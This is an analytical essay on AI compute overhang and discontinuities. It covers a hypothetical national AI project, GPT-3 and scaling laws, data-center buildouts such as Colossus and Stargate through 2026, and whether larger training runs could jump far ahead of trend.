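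Berg and Ho expect the project to be limited more by chips than by electricity. The chips would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average. A power plant of over three gigawatts has usually taken about five years to build, but power companies already planned to add 8.8 gigawatts of gas-fired generation in 2027. The government could use emergency powers to direct that capacity to the project. Berg and Ho estimate that the generating equipment would cost about $8 billion, a small part of the budget.

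Most of the 500-fold increase would happen without a national project. At fourfold growth a year, the largest training run would grow about 32 times between July 2025 and the end of 2027. That leaves a factor of about 16, or two years of growth, which matches the lead that Berg and Ho say the project would have. AI Impacts counts a jump as a discontinuity only if it is at least ten years ahead of the trend. An earlier Epoch AI study examined whether ordinary growth could produce a training run of about the same size as the project's by 2030.

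The answer is different if the baseline is a mid-2025 forecast that spending had stopped growing and only chips would improve. From that baseline, a 500-fold increase in two and a half years is about 21 years ahead of trend. But this was a poor forecast, because companies were still spending more each year.

### Chips, companies and rivals

Berg and Ho's second estimate uses the 27 million chips that American buyers would have by 2027 anyway. The national project would add no chips, only put these to work on one model. A DX rating could give the government's orders priority, but it would not by itself increase chip production. If the government instead tried to buy as many chips as companies do, in addition to theirs, manufacturers would have to double their output. Until they did, much of the money would go into higher prices. Berg and Ho acknowledge that they left out these price effects.

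About 90 percent of the Manhattan Project's money went into building factories and producing uranium and plutonium, because no industry existed to make them. A national AI project would instead have to compete with, or take over, an industry that is already expanding about as fast as it can. The project could build new chip factories, but these take years, and others could track when their output would arrive.

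Companies were also already spending on a national scale when Berg and Ho made their estimate. Berg and Ho projected that private spending on AI hardware in the United States would average about $230 billion a year through 2027, close to the whole budget for a government project in their estimate. The largest American technology companies have since raised their annual investment well above that figure, mostly for data centers. This roughly fits the argument about effort and gains, because if larger models promise large profits, companies will spend until the next dollar no longer looks worthwhile, leaving little for a government to add.

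The remaining spare capacity exists mainly because the chips are divided among several owners. Berg and Ho estimate that pooling them would multiply the largest project's compute by four or five without any new purchases, and put it about a year ahead. This is the best measure of how much a government could use at short notice. Using it would cost companies income they count on to buy more chips, since many of the existing ones are running AI models for customers.

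A government could still decide to invest much more than companies would. Companies invest only as much as they expect to be profitable, but a state that feared losing a war might care very little about profit. The German army accepted a terrible trade-off with the Paris Gun because it wanted something that no ordinary buyer would pay for. But Berg and Ho note that a war over Taiwan, the most likely cause of such fear, would also cut off many of the chips the project would need.

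Testing would slow the project further, because developers have to wait for the results of smaller trial runs. Berg and Ho think this may be one reason GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model from early 2025, took longer and needed more work than its developers expected. A careful national project would probably train several models of intermediate size before the full run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations. Its managers would then have some warning of what the final model could do, though the public might not.

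Rivals would respond too. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, four years after the United States, with much help from its spies. *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* suggests that a four-year lead was enough for a decisive military advantage. Several commenters disagree, because even in 1948 the United States had fewer than 100 bombs, many perhaps unusable, and slow bombers to deliver them. One adds that AI would be different, since software takes almost no time to copy. A national project would have an unusual advantage in deploying copies, because the same 27 million chips could run a very large number of them once training ended.

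The USCC justified its proposal by the need to stay ahead of China, and an American project would give China the same reason to start or expand its own. The American project would be hard to hide. The War Department kept most of Congress from knowing about the bomb, but people would notice if the government took control of most of the country's AI chips and more electricity than New York uses. A rival's response would shorten the lead that the first American training run was supposed to provide, without making that run any smaller, and both governments might skip the intermediate tests in their hurry.

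## GPT-3 and the unused capacity of 2020

In 2020 companies still spent very little on their largest AI models, though by 2025 they were spending on AI on a national scale. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI announced in May 2020, prompted a forecast that summer that companies could soon train models hundreds of times larger. Language models learn to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text, and they write by predicting one token after another.

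GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. According to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), that was ten times as many as in any earlier language model that used all its parameters for every token. Its predecessor, GPT-2, from early 2019, had 1.5 billion. OpenAI hardly changed the design between the two, but made the network bigger and trained it on more text.

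Li, in *OpenAI's GPT-3 Language Model*, estimated that GPT-3's training run cost $4.6 million. The estimate assumes Nvidia V100 chips that rent for $1.50 an hour and perform 28 trillion operations a second. At that speed, one chip would need 355 years. Assuming full speed lowers the estimate, since chips never sustain it throughout a training run, but leaving out special circuits in the V100 that can speed up this kind of work raises it. The estimate also excludes salaries and trial runs.

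GPT-2's training compute is less certain. The best guide is a small version of GPT-3 with 1.3 billion parameters, which took 2.38 × 10²¹ operations to train, according to *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). If GPT-2 needed about as much, GPT-3 used about 132 times as much compute as GPT-2.

| | GPT-2 (2019) | GPT-3 (2020) |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 1.5 billion | 175 billion |
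| Training text | about 10 billion tokens, possibly reused | 300 billion tokens, a few sources reused |
| Training compute | perhaps 2.4 × 10²¹ operations | 3.14 × 10²³ operations |
| Cost at Li's prices | about $35,000 | $4.6 million |

### Jones's argument

In *Are we in an AI overhang?*, Andy Jones (2020) argued that GPT-3 was cheap compared with what large companies could pay. He put the computing at about $5 million and the labor at perhaps $10 million. Google, Amazon and Microsoft were each spending around $20 billion a year on research and development and about the same on capital investment, so he found it entirely plausible that one of them would put $1 billion or more into a model 100 times larger. He expected GPT-3 to prompt such projects within months. Hardware overhang in this sense means that somebody could quickly enlarge training runs.

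Jones measured compute in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is a day of computing at 10¹⁵ operations per second, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations. GPT-3 took about 3,600. At his price of roughly $1,000 each, a billion dollars would buy a million petaflop/s-days, enough for a training run 275 times the size of GPT-3's. He thought cheaper chips might bring the price down to $25, but suspected there were other obstacles, because otherwise somebody would have built GPT-3 much sooner. Overall, he considered an increase of 100 to 1,000 times possible in the very near term.

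The argument was stronger on money than on chips, because the spare capacity a company could have used at short notice was probably well below what its budget suggested. Jones estimated that GPT-3 needed about 500 chips for a year, worth 1 percent of Nvidia's quarterly sales to data centers. A run 100 times larger would therefore have taken a whole quarter's sales, and several companies attempting one at the same time could have exhausted the supply. Jones acknowledged that manufacturers could hardly raise output within months, and he was unsure whether anyone could make half a million chips work together on one model.

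A reader of Jones's post asked why Google, whose researchers had invented the transformer, the network design behind GPT-3, had not already trained such a model. The pseudonymous writer Gwern replied that Google's two AI laboratories did not believe size alone would bring such gains. In Gwern's account, Google Brain wanted practical results soon, and DeepMind expected to build general intelligence piece by piece, modeled on the human brain. OpenAI had less money and was betting that simple designs would keep improving as they grew.

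Earlier spending supports Gwern's explanation. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) cites a rough estimate that DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays Go, cost $35 million to train in 2017. Google's parent company had therefore already spent perhaps seven times GPT-3's cost on one model. Gwern's explanation also answers AI Impacts' objection that developers would notice if extra hardware were a cheap way to improve AI, since most of them had seen the evidence up to GPT-2 and were not convinced.

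### What a scaling law predicts

OpenAI had a reason to expect that a bigger model would be better. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, had trained many small models, none with more than 1.5 billion parameters, and measured their loss. The loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, so lower is better. With the right model size and enough data, it followed a scaling law with a simple formula:

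L(C) = (C₀ / C)^0.050

Here C is the training compute and C₀ is a constant, about 3.1 × 10⁸ petaflop/s-days. Multiplying the compute by 100 multiplies the loss by 100^(−0.050), or about 0.794, so the loss falls by about 21 percent.

The formula gives a loss of about 1.76 for a training run of GPT-3's size and 1.40 for one 100 times larger. The geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gives to the correct tokens would therefore rise from 17 to 25 percent. These numbers depend on the test text and how it is split into tokens.

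GPT-3 tested the formula. Brown and colleagues found that the loss stayed close to the predicted line across another two orders of magnitude of compute. On a standard collection of news text, GPT-3's loss was 16 percent below GPT-2's, the previous best for a model without special training on that collection. The formula gives a reduction of about 22 percent for a 132-fold increase in compute, though for a different kind of text.

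Kaplan and colleagues knew that the formula had to fail eventually, since no model can predict text perfectly. They also found a contradiction in their results. The most efficient way to use more compute was to enlarge the model much faster than the training text, but a separate formula limited how well any model could do with that much text. The two formulas began to conflict at about 10,000 petaflop/s-days and a loss of 1.7, give or take a factor of ten in compute. In January 2020 Kaplan and colleagues considered that point many orders of magnitude away, but four months later the compute used to train GPT-3 came within a factor of three of it.

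A training run 100 times the size of GPT-3's would have gone well past that point, so the formula could not properly support the forecast for the models Jones had in mind. Jones listed this problem among his possible constraints but thought he might be misunderstanding it. A commenter on the post argued that the real limit was the supply of text, not compute.

Later researchers revised both the formula and the advice about data. As *Scaling Laws for Linear Complexity Language Models* (2024) explains, several groups got a better fit by adding a constant for the part of the loss that no model can remove, because language is not fully predictable. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the form

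L(C) = L∞ + A · C^(−α)

in which L∞ is this floor, and treats such a law as a description of the range people have measured, with different slopes possible elsewhere.

The floor matters more the further one extrapolates. If it is 1.0, and both curves pass through GPT-3's predicted loss of 1.76 with the same slope, then 100 times the compute lowers the loss by 18 percent on the revised curve and 21 percent on the original. With 10,000 times the compute, the figures are 28 and 37 percent. Kaplan and colleagues suggested that the distance from the floor might be a more meaningful measure. In this example, the first hundredfold increase reduces that distance by 41 percent, so a forecaster could accurately describe the same improvement as either 18 or 41 percent.

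The other revision concerned how to divide compute between a model's size and the amount of text it is trained on. Training takes about C = 6ND operations, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. *Scaling Properties of Speech Language Models* (2024) describes how Hoffmann and colleagues used this relation in 2022 to find the best split. Kaplan and colleagues had advised making the model about five times larger for every tenfold increase in compute, and only doubling the text. DeepMind's Chinchilla, which came out of Hoffmann's work, had a quarter as many parameters as the company's earlier model, Gopher, and was trained on about four times as much text, using nearly the same compute.

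The new advice increased the amount of text needed for training. Chinchilla used about 19 tokens per parameter. At that ratio, a run with 100 times GPT-3's compute needs around 10 trillion tokens. Jones had expected only a model 1,000 times larger to need that much, and he thought books alone could supply it if somebody collected them.

### Abrupt gains on single tasks

Kaplan and colleagues warned that a smooth fall in loss could hide what look like sudden changes in ability. GPT-3's arithmetic was an early example. It answered every two-digit addition problem correctly and 80 percent of three-digit ones. The next largest version, with 13 billion parameters, answered about half of the two-digit problems and less than 10 percent of the three-digit ones. On a hard test of logical inference between sentences, every smaller version did about as well as random guessing, while GPT-3 showed some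 ability. Scores rose more evenly on other tests, including those of general knowledge and most of the word puzzles that Brown and colleagues tried.

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* treats such gains as real properties of large models that no one could predict by extrapolating from small ones. The rival explanation is that the scoring creates the jump. A three-digit sum counts as correct only if every digit is right. If a model gets each digit right with probability p and its mistakes are independent, it gets all three right with probability p³. As p rises from 50 to 70 to 90 percent, the score rises from 13 to 34 to 73 percent. For five digits, it rises from 3 to 17 to 59 percent. Steady improvement on single digits then looks like an ability that appears late and suddenly, but someone who scored each digit separately would have expected it.

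GPT-3's results suggest that each side is partly right. On the same assumption, the 13-billion-parameter version got at most 46 percent of digits right in three-digit addition, and GPT-3 got 93 percent. The scoring exaggerated the gain, but accuracy on individual digits also improved greatly. The assumption is crude, since GPT-3 often forgot to carry a one, a mistake that depends on more than one digit. The rise may also have been steep but continuous, since GPT-3 used nearly 14 times the compute of the smaller model and OpenAI trained no model between the two.

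The dispute over sudden jumps is mostly about whether they would come with warning. A model's usefulness can jump even while a more sensitive score rises smoothly, since a program with one wrong symbol may not run at all. The sensitive score gives warning only if somebody measures it on smaller models beforehand, which requires knowing which abilities to look for.

### From GPT-3 to GPT-4

No company trained a model 100 times larger in 2020 or 2021. The record rose in several steps, and it took nearly three years to reach the size that Jones had described. The main steps were:

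| Model | Developer | Date | Training compute | Compared with GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | May 2020 | 3.14 × 10²³ | 1 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | Microsoft and Nvidia | October 2021 | roughly 10²⁴ | about 3 times |
| PaLM | Google | April 2022 | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 8 times |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 2 to 5 × 10²⁵ | 60 to 150 times |

OpenAI did not publish GPT-4's size. In *The Transistor Cliff*, Constantin estimates from outsiders' guesses about its parameters and training text that it used 60 to 150 times GPT-3's compute. Berg and Ho's figures imply about 64 times. Gopher and Chinchilla were important in research, but each used less than twice GPT-3's compute.

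Jones was roughly right about the size but wrong about the speed. Nine months after the post, he called it "shrill" in a comment and wrote that persuading people with large budgets to fund such projects was apparently much harder than he had thought. He still believed far larger budgets were possible, but he now saw a substantial chance of a model ten times larger within 18 months. PaLM came close to that a year later.

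The largest step, from PaLM to GPT-4, multiplied the record for training compute by between 8 and 19 in eleven months. At the usual rate, that growth would have taken at most about a year longer, and PaLM had been below the trend. From GPT-3 to GPT-4, the record grew between four and six times a year. Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* puts the general trend at four to five times a year from 2010 to May 2024. The record therefore closed a hundredfold gap while staying within about half a year of its trend.

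In the model of spare capacity, even an enormous margin produces no discontinuity if builders use it up steadily, and AI developers had been doing so for years. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, estimate that the cost of the largest training runs grew by a factor of 2.4 a year from 2016. If one company had spent the billion dollars at once and finished a run 100 times GPT-3's size within a year, it would have been about two years ahead of that trend. Compared with a trend in which spending stayed constant and only chips improved, the same run would have been about 14 years ahead.

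Sevilla and colleagues suggest several reasons why the largest models grew slowly between 2016 and early 2022, but do not claim to know how much each contributed. One is the worldwide chip shortage that began in 2020. Some graphics chips sold for up to three times their list price in Germany and Austria, and Nvidia struggled to supply its newest AI chip, the A100. Another is limited budgets. According to a report they cite, OpenAI had $500 million of computing credit from Microsoft. At Li's prices, a training run 100 times the size of GPT-3's would have used $460 million of it. Some companies may also have trained large models without announcing them.

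GPT-3 was also difficult to engineer. A model that large does not fit in one chip's memory, so engineers have to split it across many chips that constantly exchange results. Engineers often cannot correct a mistake after training. Brown and colleagues discovered that a bug had left some test questions in GPT-3's training text, but they could not afford to train the model again. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) reports that one researcher compared the work to experiments at large particle accelerators, because both need many people with different skills.

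Within two years, Google's researchers had gained the conviction that Gwern found missing in 2020. In a later comment, Gwern judged that both of Google's laboratories had moved strongly toward larger models since GPT-3, with DeepMind probably moving faster. After Google's researchers saw what GPT-3 could do, a model eight times its size followed in less than two years. This suggests that the capacity had gone unused mainly because rivals doubted it was worth using. Passenger ship owners, by contrast, could see the Great Eastern and still declined to build another.

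### The record since 2012

OpenAI had claimed that there was spare capacity before Jones did. Its 2018 *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, better known as *AI and Compute*, reported that the compute in the largest training runs had grown 300,000-fold since AlexNet in 2012, doubling every 3.4 months. It estimated that the hardware for the biggest runs cost only a few million dollars, while the world spent a trillion dollars a year on hardware. Companies also owned many more chips that they used to run finished models and could switch to training. OpenAI concluded that the trend could well continue for several more years.

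Growth in training compute then slowed. If the largest training run had kept doubling in compute every 3.4 months after AlphaGo Zero in October 2017, it would have been several hundred times larger by May 2020. The largest run by then was GPT-3, which used about 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, according to work by Lyzhov (2021) that Sevilla and colleagues cite. Lyzhov concluded that growth had stalled and estimated a doubling time of more than two years for 2018 to 2020.

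Sevilla and colleagues assembled 123 systems, against OpenAI's original 15, and found a doubling time of about six months between 2010 and 2022. Their data still gives 3.7 months for the period OpenAI studied, so OpenAI's figure was right for that period, which ended in a surge. Lyzhov measured the lull that followed. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* later confirmed the slower long-run rate.

The surge looks more like a sudden jump than any change GPT-3 brought. In late 2015 a few companies began to train models far larger than the usual ones, starting with AlphaGo, DeepMind's first Go program. Sevilla and colleagues find that these models began two to three orders of magnitude above the earlier trend, and they think bigger corporate budgets explain the gap. At the ordinary rate of growth, that step equals three to five years of progress. This is short of AI Impacts' ten-year threshold, and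 Sevilla and colleagues say the data can be read in other ways, since they first picked out the large models by eye. It is still the best example in this record of a sudden increase in company spending moving compute off its trend. After the surge, compute for these very large models grew more slowly, doubling roughly every ten months.

### Whether GPT-3 was a jump

GPT-3 was not a jump in AI training compute overall, since it used barely more than a Go program from 2017, but it was a modest jump among language models. Sevilla and colleagues find that language models' training compute doubled about every five months. At that rate, the 132-fold increase from GPT-2 to GPT-3 would have taken 34 months. It took 15, which put GPT-3 roughly a year and a half ahead of the trend. This comparison skips several models released between the two, the largest of which was Microsoft's 17-billion-parameter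 Turing-NLG of February 2020. If compute rose in proportion to parameters, GPT-3 was about a year ahead of the trend measured from Turing-NLG.

The case for a jump in capability is stronger, though it depends on the comparison. GPT-2 answered 4 percent of the questions in Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, without being trained for it. GPT-3 answered 15 percent with no examples and 30 percent after seeing some sample questions and answers. People asked to judge whether short news articles were written by a person or a machine were right 76 percent of the time with the smallest version of GPT-3 and 52 percent with the full model, which is close to chance. But their accuracy fell gradually as model size increased, and it was already down to 55 percent with the 13-billion-parameter version. The public saw a large leap mainly because OpenAI released no model between GPT-2 and GPT-3.

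GPT-3's advance was in generality. One model could attempt translation, arithmetic, trivia and fiction from a few examples, where earlier systems needed separate training for each task. Specialized systems still did better on many individual tests. For example, a specially trained model with a sixteenth of GPT-3's parameters scored higher on Natural Questions, at 37 percent. Some experts judged GPT-3 against the best score on each test, and by that measure it set a few clear records and fell just short of many others. Two years later, in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, Gwern recalled that many readers at first scoffed at the expense of training a model over 100 times larger than GPT-2 for moderate gains.

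## The giant data centers of 2024 to 2026

In 2020, when GPT-3's training run cost an estimated $4.6 million, Jones argued that a large company could put a billion dollars into one model. In 2024, Elon Musk's AI company put about $5.3 billion into the first stage of a single data center. By early 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, investment in AI data centers, hardware and networking had reached 1.4 percent of American GDP, up from 0.7 percent. The 1.4 percent share is three and a half times the Manhattan Project's in its peak year. Companies have used up much of the room Jones saw for increasing spending, and a sudden jump in capability would now have to come from the room that remains.

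### Colossus and Stargate

Musk's company, then called xAI and now SpaceXAI, began converting a former Electrolux building in Memphis, Tennessee, in April 2024. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* dates the first 25,000 Nvidia H100 chips there to August 11 and the first 100,000 to September 2. The company needed 122 days, while Epoch AI estimates that a project of this size usually takes one to two years.

Colossus 1 was built remarkably fast, but it was not much bigger than existing data centers. To compare sites with different chips, Epoch AI converts their computing power into the number of H100s that would match it. It estimates that a Google site in Papillion, Nebraska, had about 80,000 H100-equivalents in August 2024, so the first stage of Musk's site raised the record by only about a quarter.

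SpaceXAI began clearing land for the much larger Colossus 2, also in Memphis, in February 2025. It installed 110,000 of Nvidia's newer GB200 processors by October 2025, then 110,000 GB300s by April 2026 and at least 220,000 more by June, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*. Each has about as much computing power as two and a half H100s. To get power quickly, the company put gas turbines just across the state border in Mississippi, possibly because it expected faster approval there.

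Stargate is OpenAI's $500 billion plan for data centers, and its first site is in Abilene, Texas, where Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them. Builders began clearing land for the first two of eight buildings in May 2024. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* reports that the first building was fully operational by late September 2025 and estimates that the last two opened around November 1, 2026. Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* reports that the first two buildings took 12 months from the start of vertical construction, faster than any others Cleanview had measured. Later Stargate sites have taken longer and cost more than competitors' projects.

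| | Colossus 1 | Colossus 2 | Stargate Abilene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work began | April 2024 | February 2025 | May 2024 |
| First large block running | September 2024 | October 2025 | September 2025 |
| Size of that block (H100-equivalents) | 100,000 | 278,000 | 127,000 |
| Size in late November 2026 | 276,000 | 1,475,000 | 1,019,000 |
| Power for the chips | 340 MW | 1,246 MW | 824 MW |
| Estimated cost | $12.9 billion | $35.8 billion by June 2026 | $31.2 billion |

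The lead in power capacity changed twice in the autumn of 2026. In September, Colossus 2 led with an estimated 946 megawatts. By November 6, it was behind New Carlisle, an Amazon site in Indiana that serves Anthropic. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* puts New Carlisle at 1,037 megawatts. Colossus 2 led again by the end of the month, with 1,246 megawatts by Epoch AI's estimate.

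With several companies competing this closely, the record has risen without large gaps. Epoch AI estimates that computing power at the largest single site has grown 3.3-fold a year since August 2024. The estimate uses ten data points, and simulating their errors gave rates from 2.3 to 5.1. Extending the fitted line to the end of November 2026 gives a site of about 1.46 million H100-equivalents, almost exactly the size of Colossus 2. In June, Colossus 2 was about three months ahead of the line. The Great Eastern, by contrast, was five or six times as large as any trend in naval ships predicted.

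Cheaper chips explain only part of this growth. The first stage of Colossus 1 cost about $53,000 per H100-equivalent, and Colossus 2 cost about $32,000 in June 2026, so price-performance improved by roughly 32 percent a year. Over the same 21 months, the cost of the record-holding site rose nearly sevenfold. Builders have therefore kept moving closer to the limit, which leaves less room for an unexpected jump later.

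### What is left to use

In *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (Second Thoughts, 2026), Steve Newman argues that the AI boom grew out of an overhang. Before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, manufacturers were making close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games. Chip factories could easily switch to new designs, so they could shift much of that capacity to AI. Newman estimates that the world's AI computing capacity has grown by a factor of 1,000 since the beginning of 2022.

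This hardware overhang is broader than the one Jones described, because it includes factories as well as chips. It was enormous, but companies needed more than four years to use it, so growth averaged just under fivefold a year. Newman expects it to run out. He cites a forecast that AI will take most of the world's memory-chip production in 2026 and 69 percent in 2027, and he reports a common view that AI will take most advanced chip manufacturing by 2030. Further growth will then depend on new factories.

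Growth in the supply of chips has already slowed. Epoch AI finds that the computing power added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with roughly sixfold in 2023. The data since 2024 also show signs of a further slowdown, but these are not statistically significant and could reflect buyers waiting for Nvidia's next generation of chips.

Customers have also been using most of the existing computing capacity. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* reports that in late March 2026, some heavy users of Anthropic's Claude models were reaching their five-hour usage limits in 20 minutes. Rental prices for four-year-old H100s, which had been falling, began to rise sharply. Albergotti (2026), in *The compute bottleneck could be good for tech innovation*, describes several leading AI companies as worried that they had bought too little computing power, though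 a few months earlier the common fear had been that they were buying too much.

Colossus 1 was an exception because SpaceXAI had more computing power there than it could use. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to take all of it. Like the Great Eastern, the site ended up with a customer its builder had not planned for, but the handover took much less time.

Money is another limit. Epoch AI expected the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026, after which they would need to borrow or draw on savings to keep expanding at that rate. In its study of Anthropic, Epoch AI still judged financing unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. But even if AI investment rose to 10 percent of American GDP, it would be only about seven times its share in early 2026, far less than the 200-fold margin that Jones saw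 in 2020.

### From renting chips to building factories

Epoch AI's argument about lead times is that larger projects run into slower constraints, one after another. Its estimates, in Epoch AI's article on the subject, are:

| Investment by one company | Main constraint | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| under $30 million | renting chips | almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | buying chips | half a year |
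| about $3 billion | building a data center | 1 to 2 years |
| $10 billion to $30 billion | building a very large data center and its power plant | 2 to 3 years |
| about $30 billion | upgrading a chip factory | 2 years |
| about $300 billion | building a new advanced chip factory | 4 to 5 years |

A cloud company can provide a few hundred or a few thousand chips within days. That is enough for a training run of around 10²⁴ operations, about three times as many as GPT-3's training used. Tens of thousands of chips usually have to be bought, and negotiation and delivery take months. Meta waited six months for 10,000 of Nvidia's A100s. Hundreds of thousands of chips often need a new building, and a million need more than a gigawatt of power.

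Beyond that, the company needs chips that nobody is making yet. A manufacturer can add equipment to an existing factory, but the machines take 12 to 18 months to arrive, and installing them and increasing production takes more time. A new factory takes around three years to build, plus any time for permits.

As the cost of a project rises from $30 million to $300 billion, its lead time rises from almost nothing to four or five years. Epoch AI therefore estimates that each tenfold increase in cost adds about a year. OpenAI had perhaps $15 billion worth of computing hardware in 2025, and that amount was growing 2.2-fold a year. At that pace, it would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but Epoch AI's adjustment for lead times moves the date to about 2035. The added time is uncertain. Elsewhere in its article, Epoch AI seems to use eight months per tenfold increase as its central figure,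 and it considers four months plausible.

The other reason Epoch AI expects growth in steps is that profits are uncertain. Investors reacted with disbelief in early 2024 when Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure. A company that grows tenfold at a time can release a product, see what it earns and then decide whether to continue.

Scaling up in steps adds little to the total cost and can prevent a much larger loss. Suppose a company's current system cost 1 unit, and each larger one costs in proportion to its size. Going straight to a system 1,000 times larger costs 1,000 units. Getting there in three tenfold steps costs 10, 100 and 1,000 units, or 1,110 in all, which is 11 percent more, or less than that if the company can reuse anything from the smaller systems. If larger systems stop being profitable after the first step, a company scaling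 in steps finds out after spending 110 units, 89 percent less than if it had gone straight to the largest system. Scaling in steps takes longer, however, which matters to a company afraid of losing a race.

So far, builders have done better than the lead-time article predicted. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, OpenAI's compute spending is now growing threefold a year and Anthropic's fourfold. The article predicted that Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana would exceed 1.5 gigawatts only in late 2029 or 2030, but the site is now projected to be finished in 2028. Wealthy buyers in a hurry have evidently shortened some of the delays. They have not yet faced the longest delay, because no company has needed a $300 billion investment of its own.

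### Measuring a tenfold leap

Lead times make it difficult to get ahead of a trend as steep as the growth in training compute. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a range from fourfold to sixfold. By the earlier formula, a sudden tenfold leap would put a model ln(10) / ln(5), or 1.4 years, ahead of that trend. The lead would be 1.7 years with fourfold growth and 1.3 years with sixfold growth. At the fivefold rate, a thousandfold leap would put a model 4.3 years ahead, and reaching AI Impacts' ten-year threshold would take nearly ten million times the expected compute.

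All of this assumes that the larger run starts immediately. If the company first has to build a data center for it, which takes one to two years, the trend will have mostly or completely caught up by the time it opens. A surprising jump would therefore have to come from chips that are already running.

### Ways a jump could still happen

One company could put far more of its chips into a single training run. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using about 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. OpenAI split its computing that year about evenly between serving customers and research, which includes training. Much of the research share goes to experiments rather than final models. Epoch AI found that experiments used most of OpenAI's computing in 2024.

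OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said that OpenAI had trained it on somewhat more than 100,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest*. That is about 250,000 H100-equivalents, or one-seventh of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025. The table compares this run with larger ones of the same duration, assuming that training compute grows in proportion to the number of chips.

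| Chips in one training run | Compared with GPT-6 Astra | Ahead of a fivefold trend |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's research half at the end of 2025 | 3.5 times | 0.8 years |
| Everything OpenAI was using | 7 times | 1.2 years |
| Everything the five leading developers were using | 25 times | 2.0 years |
| All AI chips sold through 2025 | 81 times | 2.7 years |

Even a training run using every AI chip in the world would therefore be less than three years early. OpenAI could do roughly the run in the first row on its own if it stopped its experiments for several months. The run in the second row would also require shutting down ChatGPT, which around a billion people use. The runs in the other rows would require rivals to cooperate or a government to take over.

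OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI together used about 30 percent of the chips sold by the end of 2025. In *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Epoch AI expects OpenAI and Anthropic in particular to take a larger share over the next few years. According to its lead-time article, a developer can likewise keep enlarging its training runs fivefold a year for another year or two by giving them more of its chips, even if its total compute grows more slowly. Longer runs have contributed about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, but Epoch AI thinks runs may stop getting longer around 2027.

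A sudden jump would be further ahead of the trend if growth slowed first. If the trend were only 2.5-fold growth a year, a tenfold leap would be 2.5 years ahead, and a run on all the world's chips would be almost five years ahead, still well short of ten. The run on all the world's chips would be more than ten years ahead, at 14.6, only if the expected trend were constant spending with chips improving by 35 percent a year.

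A developer could also pool many sites to train one model. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* considers 10 gigawatts of data centers with about 3.7 million modern chips. Running for 100 days at 30 percent of full speed, the chips could complete a training run of 5 × 10²⁸ operations, 100 times the size of the run for Grok 4, a SpaceXAI model from July 2025. The 99 sites that Epoch AI tracks already had 15.7 gigawatts between them in November 2026, though some use older chips. A run of 5 × 10²⁸ operations finished that month would have been about a year and a half ahead of the trend from Grok 4. But the sites belong to many companies, and developers have linked separate campuses only for training runs smaller than the largest ones.

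Several sites could also open together, giving one company a sudden increase in computing capacity. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* records something like this for Anthropic in late October 2026. New Carlisle grew by 132,000 H100-equivalents on October 19, and Lake Mariner, another site that serves the company, grew by 234,000 on October 31. Together, these additions exceed the capacity of Colossus 1, but they are less than a third of what Anthropic was using at the end of 2025. At fourfold growth a year, an increase of that size would take a little over two months. The dates are estimates, so the openings may have been further apart.

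A larger coincidence may come around the end of 2027. Epoch AI projects about 2.25 million H100-equivalents for a site in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, that it thinks may belong to Meta, and projected 3.7 million for Hyperion. Together they would have four times the computing power of Colossus 2 in November 2026. But at the usual growth of 3.3 times a year, the largest site would have about 3.7 times that computing power by then anyway.

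### Whether larger runs brought jumps

Capability could still jump while compute follows its trend, if the next increase in size makes a model much more useful. The models of 2025 are a good test of this because several developers trained much larger models than GPT-4 within a few months of each other. *Power & grid demand*, a page on American data centers, lists Epoch AI's estimates of the models' training compute, which appear here alongside GPT-4's.

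| Model | Developer | Release | Training compute (operations) | Compared with GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | about 2 × 10²⁵ | 1 |
| Grok 3 | xAI | February 2025 | about 3 × 10²⁶ | 16 times |
| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI | February 2025 | about 4 × 10²⁶ | 20 times |
| Grok 4 | xAI | July 2025 | about 5 × 10²⁶ | 25 times |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August 2025 | about 6 × 10²⁵ | 3 times |

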